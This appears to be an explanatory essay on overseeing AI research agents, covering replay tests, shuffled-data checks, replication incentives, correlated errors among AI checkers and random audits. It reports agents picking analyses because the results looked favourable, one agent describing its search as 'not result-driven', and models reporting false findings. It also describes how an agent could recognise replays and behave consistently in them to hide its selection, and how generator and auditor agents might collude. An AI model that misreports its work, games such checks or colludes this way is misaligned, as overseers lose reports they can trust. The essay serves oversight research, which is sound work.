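| Simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

Replay removes nearly all of the false findings, but also some true ones. With the smaller effect, half of the agent's findings lose their significance. Some of them should, because in 12 of those 99 datasets the agent had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect.

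For the smaller effect in the table, the agent reports significance 100% of the time if the effect exists and 98% of the time if it doesn't. An editor who starts out thinking the claim is as likely true as false should therefore raise their belief only from 50% to 50.5% after the agent reports a significant result. The replay test passes 49.5% of the time if the effect exists, and with the same number of replays it passed 2% of the time when there was no effect, so a result that passes should raise the editor's belief to 96%. The 2% comes from two datasets out of 99. If the rate were 5%, the editor's belief should rise to 91%.

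The number of replays needed depends on how consistent the agent is. In a simpler test, where a fixed rule made the selection and the right answer was known, 25 replays per group led to the same decision as the exact correction 96% of the time. With real agents and an open-ended prompt, the researchers used 240 to 640 replays per finding, and their two applications took 1,000 and 3,000. In the persona study, one agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If replays cost the same, 240 would cost about $400, close to what economics journals pay on average to reproduce a study by hand, and 3,000 about $5,000.

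The overseer can first run a small pilot batch to estimate how often the agent picks the analysis in each group, then split the remaining replays between the groups in the most informative way. The researchers found that this cut the number of replays they needed by a factor of three to five.

### Two applications

In the first application, the prompt came from a fictional researcher who worked with pro-immigration groups and wanted the most compelling finding about immigration and support for the welfare state. The data covered about 155,000 people in 46 countries. GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression for six survey questions, found a negative estimate every time, and led with the question that had "the clearest negative estimate". It reported that where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, with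 p = 0.0123. In its log, it described the search as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

In replays on subsamples of 16 countries, the agent picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. This gave a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value to 0.0299, still significant. If the six tests had been independent and the agent had reported the smallest p-value, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.07.

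Each subsample contains 16 of the 46 countries, a large share, so the subsamples may still carry some of the influence that led the agent to its choice. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this influence can shift the chance of picking an analysis by at most √(m/2n × ln(1/ρ)), where m and n are the sizes of the subsample and the full data and ρ is the chance of picking the analysis on the full data. The agent picked the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs on the full data, which puts the limit at about 27 percentage points. That is a worst case, but it is much larger than the nine-point gap between the two groups of replays.

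The second application used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants, which compared New Jersey, where the minimum wage had gone up, with neighbouring Pennsylvania. The agent was told to report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). It chose this analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, a multiplier of 1.72, so the corrected p-value was 0.043. Its upper confidence limit was 0.052, just too high to pass the test.

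Two stronger GPT models had similar multipliers, 1.79 and 1.98. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 because it chose the same analysis in 90% of replays, whatever the result. In its original run, it declined to lead with its strongest result, explaining that it had looked at about 30 results and that singling out the lowest p-value would make the evidence seem better than it was. Its p-value stayed at 0.041 after replay, so replay barely changes the p-value of a consistent agent. The same model led with a false finding in 74% of the empty trials, which suggests that its restraint depends on the task.

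### Why counting the tests is not enough

With a complete log, the overseer could count the tests the agent ran and apply a standard correction for multiple tests. Agents sometimes do this unprompted. In the minimum wage application, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had tried and multiplied its p-value of 0.027 by 26. The result was 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. Replay gave a p-value of 0.053.

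The agent's count of its tests is a poor guide to how many chances it had of a lucky result, because the count depends on the data. In replays on subsamples, the same agent counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests. The 26 specifications it listed overlapped heavily, so they gave it far fewer than 26 separate chances. But the list left out analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different, and across all the replays it reported 129 distinct analyses.

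An experiment with known selection rules shows that knowing how many tests were available does little to help interpret a reported p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and varied the rule for choosing among them. Under every rule, it reported the same regression with the same p-value on the full data.

| Rule for choosing what to report | Reported p-value | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Exact answer |
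|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report one regression named in advance | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most strongly negative of the 108 | 0.026 | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

Multiplying each p-value by 108 would have given a corrected p-value of 1 in every row. The rule that sounds most respectable has the largest correction, because an analyst following it starts with a planned analysis and abandons it only when its result is disappointing. The planned regression is then reported almost only when it is significant, so the receiver learns very little from its significance.

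The agents' own corrections are also inconsistent. On 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time, but in 40 runs it corrected for 18 tests and in the other nine it did not correct at all. Its own corrections kept 30 of the 49 true findings, while a correction based on how it selected that analysis kept 39.

### Where replay breaks down

Replay covers only the choices that the agent made after receiving its prompt. If a researcher reads the first results and then asks for another control variable, the researcher has done some of the selecting and cannot be re-run as the agent can. The same problem arises if someone asks about 20 outcomes in 20 separate sessions and submits the best. Even if each session had a multiplier of 1, the chance of a false positive would be 64%. The method therefore suits an overseer who wrote the prompt and receives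 every report. It is much less useful to a journal that sees only the final session of a long collaboration.

Re-running the agent to correct a result also requires that it sometimes choose the same analysis again. In the simulated trials without an effect, GPT-6-Luna picked its original analysis in about 10% of favourable replays and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. In 19 of the 99 datasets it never picked that analysis again, so the researchers could not estimate a correction and treated the result as not significant. That is a reasonable default for an overseer, but an honest agent that explores widely will also lose findings this way. A narrower prompt makes the agent more likely to repeat its analysis.

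An agent that recognises a replay may behave differently in it. In early experiments, agents noticed that the documented sample size didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers changed the documentation to fit each subsample. They also worried that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had shown restraint on the minimum wage data because it recognised the famous study, which it named in 19% of its replays. When they disguised the data, it named the study in 11% of replays, and the multiplier rose only from 1.00 to 1.01.

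These clues were accidental. An agent that wanted to hide its selection could search freely in the original run, then pick the same analysis whatever the result whenever it suspected a replay. This would give it a multiplier of 1. The experiments did not test for this. The best protection is to make replays indistinguishable from ordinary work, for instance by sometimes giving the agent small datasets for real tasks.

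Replay also requires access to the same model. Most models run on their developer's servers, and once the developer withdraws a version, nobody outside can replay it. A newer version is a poor substitute because its multiplier would reflect its own habits, not those of the agent that wrote the report. The persona effect, for example, disappeared between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5. The overseer should therefore run the replays when the report arrives, or at least before the model is retired.

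Outside readers usually lack the basic materials for re-running an agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out research and found that code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

### Changing the data or the prompt

Rewolinski and colleagues (2026) propose simpler perturbation checks, which alter the agent's input and test whether its conclusion changes as it should. For example, the overseer can randomly reassign the treatment labels in data from a randomised trial, which removes any effect, and give the agent the shuffled data with the usual prompt. An agent that tests one hypothesis fixed in advance will report a significant result about 5% of the time.

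This takes far fewer runs than replay. If the overseer shuffles the data 20 times and flags any agent that reports significance at least four times, an honest agent would be flagged less than 2% of the time. Even Claude Opus 5.5 would be flagged more than 99% of the time if it behaved as it did in the empty trials.

A flag from the shuffled-data test reflects the agent's habits under that prompt, whereas replay measures how much the data influenced one choice. An agent with a bad record on shuffled data may still have reported a real effect, and the overseer would need replay or fresh data to find out. Shuffling also works best when the treatment was randomly assigned. In observational data it removes the effect and the confounding together, so an agent could pass the test and still mistake confounding for an effect in the real data.

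Another option is to keep the data fixed and change the prompt. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* runs agents with different personas, collects every analysis they try, and calculates an "m-value", the probability that an analysis from this collection gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the analyses human teams reported in the immigration study, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%.

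The m-value and the corrected p-value can disagree because they measure different things. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for their immigration finding, so the estimate was unremarkable among the 811 analyses that agents with various viewpoints had tried. But the replays showed that the agent had favoured it when it looked good. The m-value also depends on which personas the overseer includes. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make a strongly negative estimate look more ordinary, even with the same data and analysis.

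## Who carries out the check, and with what incentives

Few people re-run reported results. Economists learned how much this mattered from *Replication in Empirical Economics* (Dewald, Thursby and Anderson, 1986), which describes a two-year attempt to reproduce articles from the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* using the authors' own programs and data. It concluded that inadvertent errors were commonplace in published work. According to Hamermesh (2007), in *Replication in Economics*, only about a third of the authors sent their material, and few of the errors were serious enough to change a conclusion. McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006) describe the project more bleakly, saying it succeeded for two articles out of 54. Both accounts can be right, because a conclusion may hold even when nobody can reproduce the exact numbers.

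Most journals did nothing in response, according to McCullough and colleagues. The *American Economic Review* asked authors to promise to share their data on request, and from 2005 it required them to deposit the data on a website. But making data available did not produce many checks. Hamermesh surveyed authors in two labour economics journals that told readers the data were available, and 67% of authors in one and 54% in the other had never received a request. Other researchers had asked for one of his own datasets over 20 times, all but once for use in teaching. *Labour Economics* invited replications when it launched in 1993 but dropped the invitation a few years later because it had received none. Wagner, Mueller-Langer and colleagues (2017), in *The Economics of Replication*, found that replications made up less than 0.1% of publications in the top 50 economics journals between 1974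 and 2014.

### Why so few people check

Replication is what economists call a public good, because one person does the work and everyone benefits. Suppose a check takes 40 days and would save each of 200 readers two days of building on a false result. The check would save the readers 400 days in total, but any reader who did it alone would spend 40 days to save two, so each is better off waiting for someone else to do it.

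Academic credit could give researchers a reason to replicate, but it mostly goes to new findings. The replications that do earn credit are those that contradict the original. *Incentives for Replication in Economics* surveyed journal editors about re-runs of original code and data. Almost all said they would in principle publish a re-run that overturned a result, but only 29% would consider publishing one that confirmed it.

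Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, found a milder version of this in an experiment where political science professors judged descriptions of studies. The professors favoured new studies over replications, and contradictory replications over confirming ones, but both preferences were notably smaller than the familiar preference for significant results. The two groups worked in different fields and answered different questions, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but both were biased in the same direction.

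A failed replication can also lead to conflict. Duvendack, Palmer-Jones and Reed (2017), in *What Is Meant by “Replication” and Why Does It Encounter Resistance*, report that colleagues may suspect replicators of distrust or malice, and that both sides can feel bullied. In *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026), researchers complained that replication took as much work as original research but earned less credit, and one said the community often attacks people who contradict an earlier result.

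Punishing bad research more harshly may not fix this. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) models research habits as traits that spread when they help a laboratory succeed. In the model, the habit of replicating other people's work always dies out, even when a failed replication heavily penalizes the laboratory that published the original.

### When the checker knows the sender

*Collusive and Adversarial Replication* (Bouyamourn, 2024) models how credit and friendship together affect replication. A researcher who has found no effect can admit it or claim an effect anyway. A colleague then decides whether to replicate the paper, and replication always reveals the truth. The researcher gets 1 if the paper survives, plus a novelty premium ν if it claims an effect, and −1 if the colleague debunks it. The colleague gets 1 for debunking a false claim or a smaller reward χ for confirming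 a true one, and loses κ for either. The colleague is also attached to the researcher to a degree θ, between 0 and 1, and so gains θ if the paper survives and loses θ if it is debunked.

Suppose that researchers always claim an effect, and that a share β of the claims are true. Replicating then brings the colleague β(χ + θ − κ) + (1 − β)(1 − θ − κ) on average, while leaving the paper alone brings θ. The colleague therefore replicates only if θ is no more than

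1/2 + (βχ − κ) ÷ 2(1 − β).

The researcher doesn't know θ, only the probability P that the colleague will replicate. A researcher who found no effect gets a reward of 1 for admitting it. Falsely claiming an effect brings 1 + ν, where ν is the novelty premium, if the colleague doesn't replicate, and −1 if the colleague does. The false claim therefore has the higher expected reward whenever P is below ν/(2 + ν), which is one third when ν is 1.

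The table shows P when 40% of claims are true and a confirmation is rewarded half as much as a debunking. The average attachment is 0.5 in the loosely connected field and 0.75 in the close-knit field.

| Cost of replicating, as a share of the reward for debunking | Loosely connected field | Close-knit field |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 7% |
| 10% | 58% | 20% |
| Almost nothing | 67% | 30% |

In a close-knit field, researchers benefit from making false claims even when replication takes almost no resources. Bouyamourn concludes that making replication easier is not enough if the people able to do it are reluctant. He recommends random audits, in which someone assigns the check, so that it no longer depends on a colleague's attachments.

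This example overstates how well real checks work in two ways. It assumes that replication always exposes a false claim, whereas one fresh run catches an agent that reported the best of 20 seeds only 34% of the time. Bouyamourn also assumes that the credit for confirming a result outweighs the effort, which looks doubtful when so few editors would consider publishing a confirmation. If the effort outweighs the credit, nobody replicates in a field where everyone is honest, and making false claims then becomes worthwhile.

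### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists met the same problem in cryptocurrencies. Until 2022 Ethereum depended, as Bitcoin still does, on "miners", computers that raced to add the next batch of transactions to a shared public ledger. The winner earned new coins and fees. The others were supposed to verify the winner's batch, but Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) that they received no reward for doing so. A miner who stopped to check fell behind in the race, but one who didn't risked building on an invalid batch. Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. In July of that year it temporarily disrupted the whole Bitcoin network.

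If researchers report their results honestly, checks find nothing, so checkers stop, and researchers can then report dishonestly without being caught. Game theorists call such situations inspection games.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* why the two simplest ways of paying checkers fail. A fee for each check attracts people but gives them no reason to check carefully, since they earn the same for a glance. A reward for each error found gives them a reason to be careful only if they expect to find errors. A forum thread, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, makes the point with a comparison to police officers, whose jobs nobody would want if the only pay came from solving crimes.

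Teutsch and Reitwießner propose rewarding people who find errors and making sure there are some to find. Their system, TrueBit, pays strangers to carry out computations, and in about one of every thousand tasks it requires the person doing the work to submit a wrong answer. A checker who catches it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which answers are planted, so they have an incentive to check every one.

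The jackpot for finding a planted error has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. Kohler and colleagues' AI agent rebuilt published analyses for $7.54 a paper. At that price, if one report in a thousand contained a planted error, the jackpot would have to be at least $7,540, or twice that if a careful checker caught only half of the planted errors. Planting errors in one report in 20 would lower the $7,540 to about $150, but somebody would have to produce many more false reports. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that users would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of a computation to have it reliably checked, partly because people want extra pay for work that is rewarded so rarely.

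Fines for negligent checkers help too. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) analyses a network of honest, selfish and malicious participants. Without changes to the rules, selfish participants skip the checking and rely on others to do it. Fines make checking their best choice, but this may not hold if the mix of participants changes. Combining fines with planted errors makes checking the best choice as long as the numbers of selfish and malicious participants stay below certain limits.

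In these systems, a dispute about a computation ends when the network recomputes the single step on which the two sides disagree. Research lacks this advantage because no single step shows that a sender left out 19 other runs. An overseer can still test a checker by running 20 seeds itself and secretly adding a report of the best one to the checker's queue. It should plant honest single-seed reports as well. A careful checker with one fresh run per report would flag about 34% of the selected reports and 5% of the honest ones, while a lazy checker who flagged reports at random would flag about the same share of both. Luck could easily hide that difference in a small sample, so the overseer should judge the checker on dozens of planted reports.

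Planting false reports is practical only where someone can withdraw them before anyone relies on them. An overseer can do that, and so can a journal's editor during review, but nobody could responsibly plant false reports in the published literature.

### Who pays in practice

Large-scale replication has mostly relied on funders that had their own reasons to want it. DARPA, for example, paid for SCORE because it wanted automated tools for judging research. The Center for Open Science coordinated the replications, and 865 researchers took part in the programme. A contract can pay researchers for completing a study whatever they find, which removes the bias towards overturning results. But contract-funded programmes are slow and temporary. SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026, when the papers it examined were eight to 17 years old.

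Charities and public agencies pay for narrower programmes. Duvendack and colleagues mention 3ie, which funds replications of important papers in development economics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has set up a programme in which scientists put forward their own studies for contract laboratories to repeat. In 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, made replication one of his priorities. Scientists who doubt their own results have little reason to volunteer them, so the success rate of such a programme would be a poor guide to biomedical research as a whole.

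The Institute for Replication rewards replicators mainly with authorship. They become co-authors of a large joint paper whether or not the original studies hold up, so they gain nothing by finding fault. They also gain nothing by being thorough, which may help explain why the average team in the 2024 experiment with AI overlooked most of the known errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner predicted that paying a fee for each check would have the same weakness.

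*An Economic Approach to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science* proposes that the original researchers themselves offer co-authorship to replicators. Its authors had an unexpected experimental result and promised never to submit it to a journal on its own. They posted it as a working paper and invited others to replicate it in return for co-authorship of a second paper that would include every replication. Both sides get a publication, but the original team must be willing to wait.

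Journals can also employ the checkers. *Incentives for Replication in Economics* recommends that journals re-run the code themselves between accepting an article and publishing it. Salaried staff have no paper of their own at stake, every author gets the same treatment, and an author waiting for publication has a strong reason to answer questions. The journal bears the cost, or authors do through fees. The American Economic Association's data editor already works this way, but such checks cover only the existing code and data, so they would miss most selective reporting.

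Most other scrutiny comes from unpaid reviewers, who are increasingly scarce. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data showing that researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. In Achim's model, AI makes research cheaper to produce, so weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones. Beyond a certain point, even an editor who makes the best possible use of reviewers' time spends more of it on weaker work, and reviewers offer less time because they see less value in reviewing. Achim considers submission fees, which would make imitation costly again, and a market in which researchers pay for the reviewing they use.

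Readers could check results themselves, but *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows how scarce attention discourages this. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or verify it before using it. If using a correct paper gains the reader 100 points, using a wrong one loses 100, and verifying takes 20, then verification is worthwhile for papers with between a 20% and an 80% chance of being correct. The reader ignores papers below that range and trusts those above it. As the number of papers grows but the reader's attention doesn't, the attention needed to verify each one becomes more valuable, so the range narrows. It disappears when verification takes 50 points.

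A company that uses AI agents for its own research has a stronger incentive to check the results. It pays for the re-runs and also suffers if it acts on a false result, so it has no public-goods problem. The problem returns when the company reports the same results to outsiders, because it is then the sender of results that others may rely on.

### Checkers with an interest in the answer

Replicators can also report results selectively. Suppose a claim is true and each independent replication has 80% power. An honest replicator who runs one replication has a 20% chance of reporting a failure. One who wants a failure, tries up to five versions and reports only the first that fails has a 67% chance. That report may describe the failed version accurately, but it misleads readers by omitting any successes that came before it.

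A hostile replicator who tries up to five times to get a failure still provides some information. If an editor initially thinks a claim is as likely true as false, a failure reported by an honest replicator should lower the editor's belief to 17%, but one reported by the hostile replicator should lower it only to 40%. If the hostile replicator reports a success, the editor should be almost certain that the claim is true, because a false claim would practically never pass five tests. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *To Replicate or Not To Replicate?*, likewise find in their model that replications remain important when they are subject to bias.

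Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that this happens without deliberate hostility. Their example is a finding that asking people about "being a voter" rather than "voting" raised turnout. A later, larger field experiment found no such effect. They reanalysed its data and argue that ordinary choices of design and analysis had made a successful replication look like a failure. They argue that preregistration does not solve the problem, because a replicator can register a plan that is unlikely to detect the effect. But Bryan had led the original study, so he too had an interest in the answer.

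Replicators can also have an interest in confirming a result. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), four laboratories produced 16 new findings and then repeated one another's experiments. The replications were significant in the expected direction 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects, and when one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was 97% as large. Protzko and colleagues credited practices such as large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

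The journal retracted the article in September 2024. After critics examined the project's records, the editors found that the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the title, although the article said they had. The editors also concluded that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and that the project had originally set out to test something else. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about preregistration but disputed the other concerns.

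The retraction removes the article's support for the claim that those practices produced the high replication rate. It does not show that the 16 findings were false, and the replications may well have gone as described. One of the researchers was Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, so expertise in replication is evidently not enough to prevent this kind of mistake. The critics could find it because they had the project's registered plans to compare with the article.

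### AI checkers that share the sender's errors

Checking takes the least effort when whoever reports a result also checks it. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight AI agents that had to reproduce their results before reporting with eight that did not have to. All eight in the first group independently re-derived their main numbers from saved inputs, but only one in the second group did. The required checks may have displaced other work, since the second group made more efforts such as trying to disprove its own claims (17 across four measures, against 10 in the first group). The researchers detected no improvement in the conclusions, but nearly all 16 agents reached the same one, so the experiment could hardly have shown any. Self-checks have a more basic flaw as a guard against selective reporting, because an agent that selects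 which runs to report can also select which checks to report.

A second AI model may miss many of the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors will get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, 12% will get past both. If the checkers are copies that fail on the same cases, the second will catch no additional errors.

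Measurements suggest that models share errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between larger and more accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

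These studies used test questions, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for errors in research code. An overseer could measure it directly by planting errors in reports, giving the same reports to both checkers, and counting how often both miss the same error.

Shared errors matter most when the checker must read or judge something, such as whether a control variable makes sense. They matter much less when the checker only runs the sender's program with a fresh seed, because the result depends on the program and the seed, not on which model started it. An overseer with only one model available should therefore favour mechanical checks. A person should choose the seeds or hold the clean data, so that the checker can't select among its own runs.

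A check is also less reliable if the checker shares interests with whoever produced the result. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a market in which AI agents earn money for replicating each other's work, with money held in escrow to fund a bounty for an independent laboratory to carry out each check. It warns that agents that generate ideas might collude with agents that audit them, which would undo the benefit of paying for checks.

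### Outside re-runs of AI benchmark scores

AI developers usually publish test scores for their own models, and outside organisations re-run some of the tests. Scores can depend heavily on the set-up. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026), published the day OpenAI launched the model, reports two scores on a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% in software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

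Both scores came from the same outside evaluator, and neither is wrong. The first is better for comparing models, and the second shows what the model can do with tools built for it. OpenAI's announcement described the model as having saturated the benchmark, which fits only the second score. A reader who saw only that description would not have known that the choice of software changed the score by 37 percentage points. The foundation handled this well by publishing both scores and saying which one it treats as comparable.

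An outside evaluator can also make it easier for developers to publish only their best results. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some developers could test many private variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above the true value. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

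Fresh votes after release would remove the luck involved in picking the top-scoring variant, but only if the developer released that variant. Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the model it released to the public ranked far lower once the Arena added it. Unlike other checkers, an evaluator that hosts private tests has a record of how many variants the developer tried, and it could publish that number beside each score.

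## Choosing which results to re-run

A receiver who can check only some results has to decide which ones. If the sender decides instead, the check is almost useless, as Sekeres shows by adding random audits to the model of the editor and the researcher. In the model, each claim has a fixed list of reasonable tests. The researcher runs as many as they like and shows the editor the favourable ones. The editor then picks tests from the list at random, and the researcher or a referee runs them.

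Suppose one claim in ten is true, so the odds that a given claim is true start at 1 to 9. Each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A favourable result on a random test is 16 times as likely if the claim is true (80% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 16. They become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. An unfavourable result is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false (95% against 20%), so it divides the odds by 4.75.

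Suppose the researcher ran 50 tests and reports one favourable result. Finding at least one was practically certain if the claim is true, but the chance was still 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, if it is false. The result therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.08.

| What the editor sees | Correct belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One favourable test that the researcher found in 50 tries | 10.7% |
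| One random test, favourable | 64% |
| Two random tests, one favourable | 27% |
| Two random tests, both favourable | 97% |

The editor's favourable test is better evidence than the researcher's, even if both have the same specification and p-value, because only the researcher had seen the result before choosing the test.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) derives the same collapse from a model in which the researcher tries one specification after another and stops at the first significant result. After each null result, the researcher may also publish it and stop, or hide it and try again. With the rates above and no limit on the number of tries, a significant result leaves the editor's confidence at 10% if the researcher always hides null results, but at 51% if they publish half of them. Publishing some null results therefore restores much of the value of the evidence, though the editor needs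 to know how often the researcher does so.

### How many random tests to run

The number depends on how much harm a false claim would do. In Sekeres's model, publishing a true claim gains 1, publishing a false one loses some amount ℓ, and rejecting a claim gains nothing. The editor should publish when the probability that the claim is true is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ). If ℓ is 9, the editor needs to be 90% sure. A single random test can never provide that much assurance here, because even a favourable one gives only 64%. With more tests, the rule becomes a pass mark:

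| Random tests | Favourable results needed | True claims that pass | False claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 4 | 99% | 0.04% |

Going from two tests to five mostly helps honest researchers, whose true claims no longer fail because of one unlucky result.

For larger audits, Sekeres gives an approximate formula for the number of tests, r:

r ≈ ln(1/ε) ÷ [λ ln(λ/α) + (1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/(1 − α))],

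where ε is the chance the editor will accept that a false claim passes, λ is the share of tests that must come out favourable, and α is the false-positive rate. If half the tests must be favourable and the editor accepts a 0.1% risk, the formula gives 8.3. An exact calculation shows that seven tests are enough, so the formula is slightly cautious for small numbers.

The formula doesn't depend on how many tests the researcher ran. If the editor relied on tests that the researcher had picked, keeping the risk to 0.1% would require nine favourable results from a researcher who had tried 50 tests, and more than 70 from one who had tried 1,000. The editor usually doesn't know how many the researcher tried.

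These calculations assume that, once we know whether the claim is true, each test's result is independent of the others. Sekeres calls this a failing of the analysis, because tests of one hypothesis often use the same data. If the second random test repeats the first result half the time and is otherwise independent, two favourable results raise the editor's belief to 75%, not 97%. An editor who draws several specifications for one dataset should therefore count them as fewer independent tests than the number drawn. Overlap also gives the researcher fewer separate chances of a lucky result, but *The Certainty Bound* notes that the collapse needs only a search long enough to make a false positive nearly certain.

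### What cheap analysis does to the old standard

Editors have long accepted a set of robustness checks that the author chose. This worked tolerably well while each analysis took days, because few authors had time to try many. Fishman and Sekeres estimated how much AI agents have shortened this work. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb's blog summary of their working paper, reports that an agent reproduced a paper's main result in 14 minutes, while the fastest human team in a set of 41 reanalyses needed 40 hours.

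In Fishman and Sekeres's model, a researcher keeps running tests until another one costs more than it is likely to bring in. When tests become 172 times cheaper, the researcher can search much longer, and the editor has to ask for more checks to keep the share of false findings at 5%. The number of checks rises from 50, the median number of regressions that authors in their sample reported, to the 7,000 that Hullman cites. They found that related specifications overlapped only a little, so 100 tests were worth about 85 independent ones. Demanding a lower p-value would work less well than demanding more checks, because the researcher would respond by searching longer.

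Fishman and Sekeres describe the figure of 7,000 as illustrative and don't expect anyone to meet it. It rests on a single timing and on 103 papers from the journals of one economics association. The timing may exaggerate how much faster checks have become, since reproducing a main result is only the first part of a reanalysis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents carried out full robustness assessments of ten papers, and the median assessment took 3.2 hours of agent time, about a twelfth of 40 hours. If the number of checks has to rise roughly in proportion to the speedup, a twelvefold speedup would still require several hundred checks.

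Cheaper analysis also helps the receiver, because an editor who can run tests at low cost has less reason to rely on the author's selection. Those assessments cost between $28 and $96 per paper, with a median of $56, whereas reproducing a study by hand costs economics journals about $365. Hullman suggests that a large replication project, which used to take years, may become one graduate student's summer work.

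### Fixing the list before the results

Random draws are informative only if the sender did not shape the list after seeing the results. Suppose a false claim has 100 possible specifications, of which five come out significant by luck. If the sender lists only those five as reasonable, every draw from the list will support the claim.

Sekeres sets three conditions for the list. It must be defined before anyone knows the outcomes, or by a procedure that others can audit. It must include the alternatives that a sceptical but reasonable reader would want to see. And every test on it must address the same claim, because otherwise a test's result may not be evidence for or against that claim.

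Fishman and Sekeres built a system that meets part of the first condition. One AI agent writes the list of specifications, a second edits it, software runs only what is on the list, and another agent then looks for departures from it. This stops a sender from adding or dropping specifications during the run. But a sender who already has the data could explore the data before writing the list, so it is safer for the receiver to write the list, or to release the data only once a list exists.

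The receiver could also leave the choice to its own agent. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reads a paper, picks defensible alternatives to the author's analysis, and runs them one at a time with everything else unchanged. The sender has no say in which alternatives it picks. However, a sender with access to the same agent and prompt could run it before submitting, see what it tends to pick, and change the analysis until it passes. Sekeres notes that new AI tools that simulate peer review may let authors anticipate a reviewer. Drawing at random from a long list written by the agent would make its choices harder to anticipate.

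Even a complete check of one claim does not protect against a sender who searched across many claims. Suppose each claim has only five reasonable tests, and the editor runs all five and requires three favourable results. A false claim passes 0.12% of the time. But a sender who looks at 100 false claims has an 11% chance of finding at least one that passes, and with 1,000 claims the chance is 69%. If the sender submits that claim, the editor's tests will only reproduce results the sender has already seen.

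The receiver can avoid this problem by testing on something the sender could not search, such as held-out data, a new experiment, or a new seed that the receiver picks after the report arrives. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) applies the idea to searches that nobody could list in advance. Agents looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts while the system logged every specification they tried, and an evaluation on held-out data followed. The agents found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks, so a receiver need not forbid searching to guard against this problem.

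### When the sender can point to the evidence

There is a case for letting the person making a claim choose which part of it is checked. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request and can verify only one fact. In one example, a request has two aspects, each with a value between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. The listener wants to accept if the values add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both values and always wants the request accepted.

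If the listener always checks the same aspect and accepts when its value is at least a half, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. The error rate falls to a sixth, the lowest any rule can achieve, if the listener lets the speaker choose which aspect to reveal and accepts when its value is at least two thirds.

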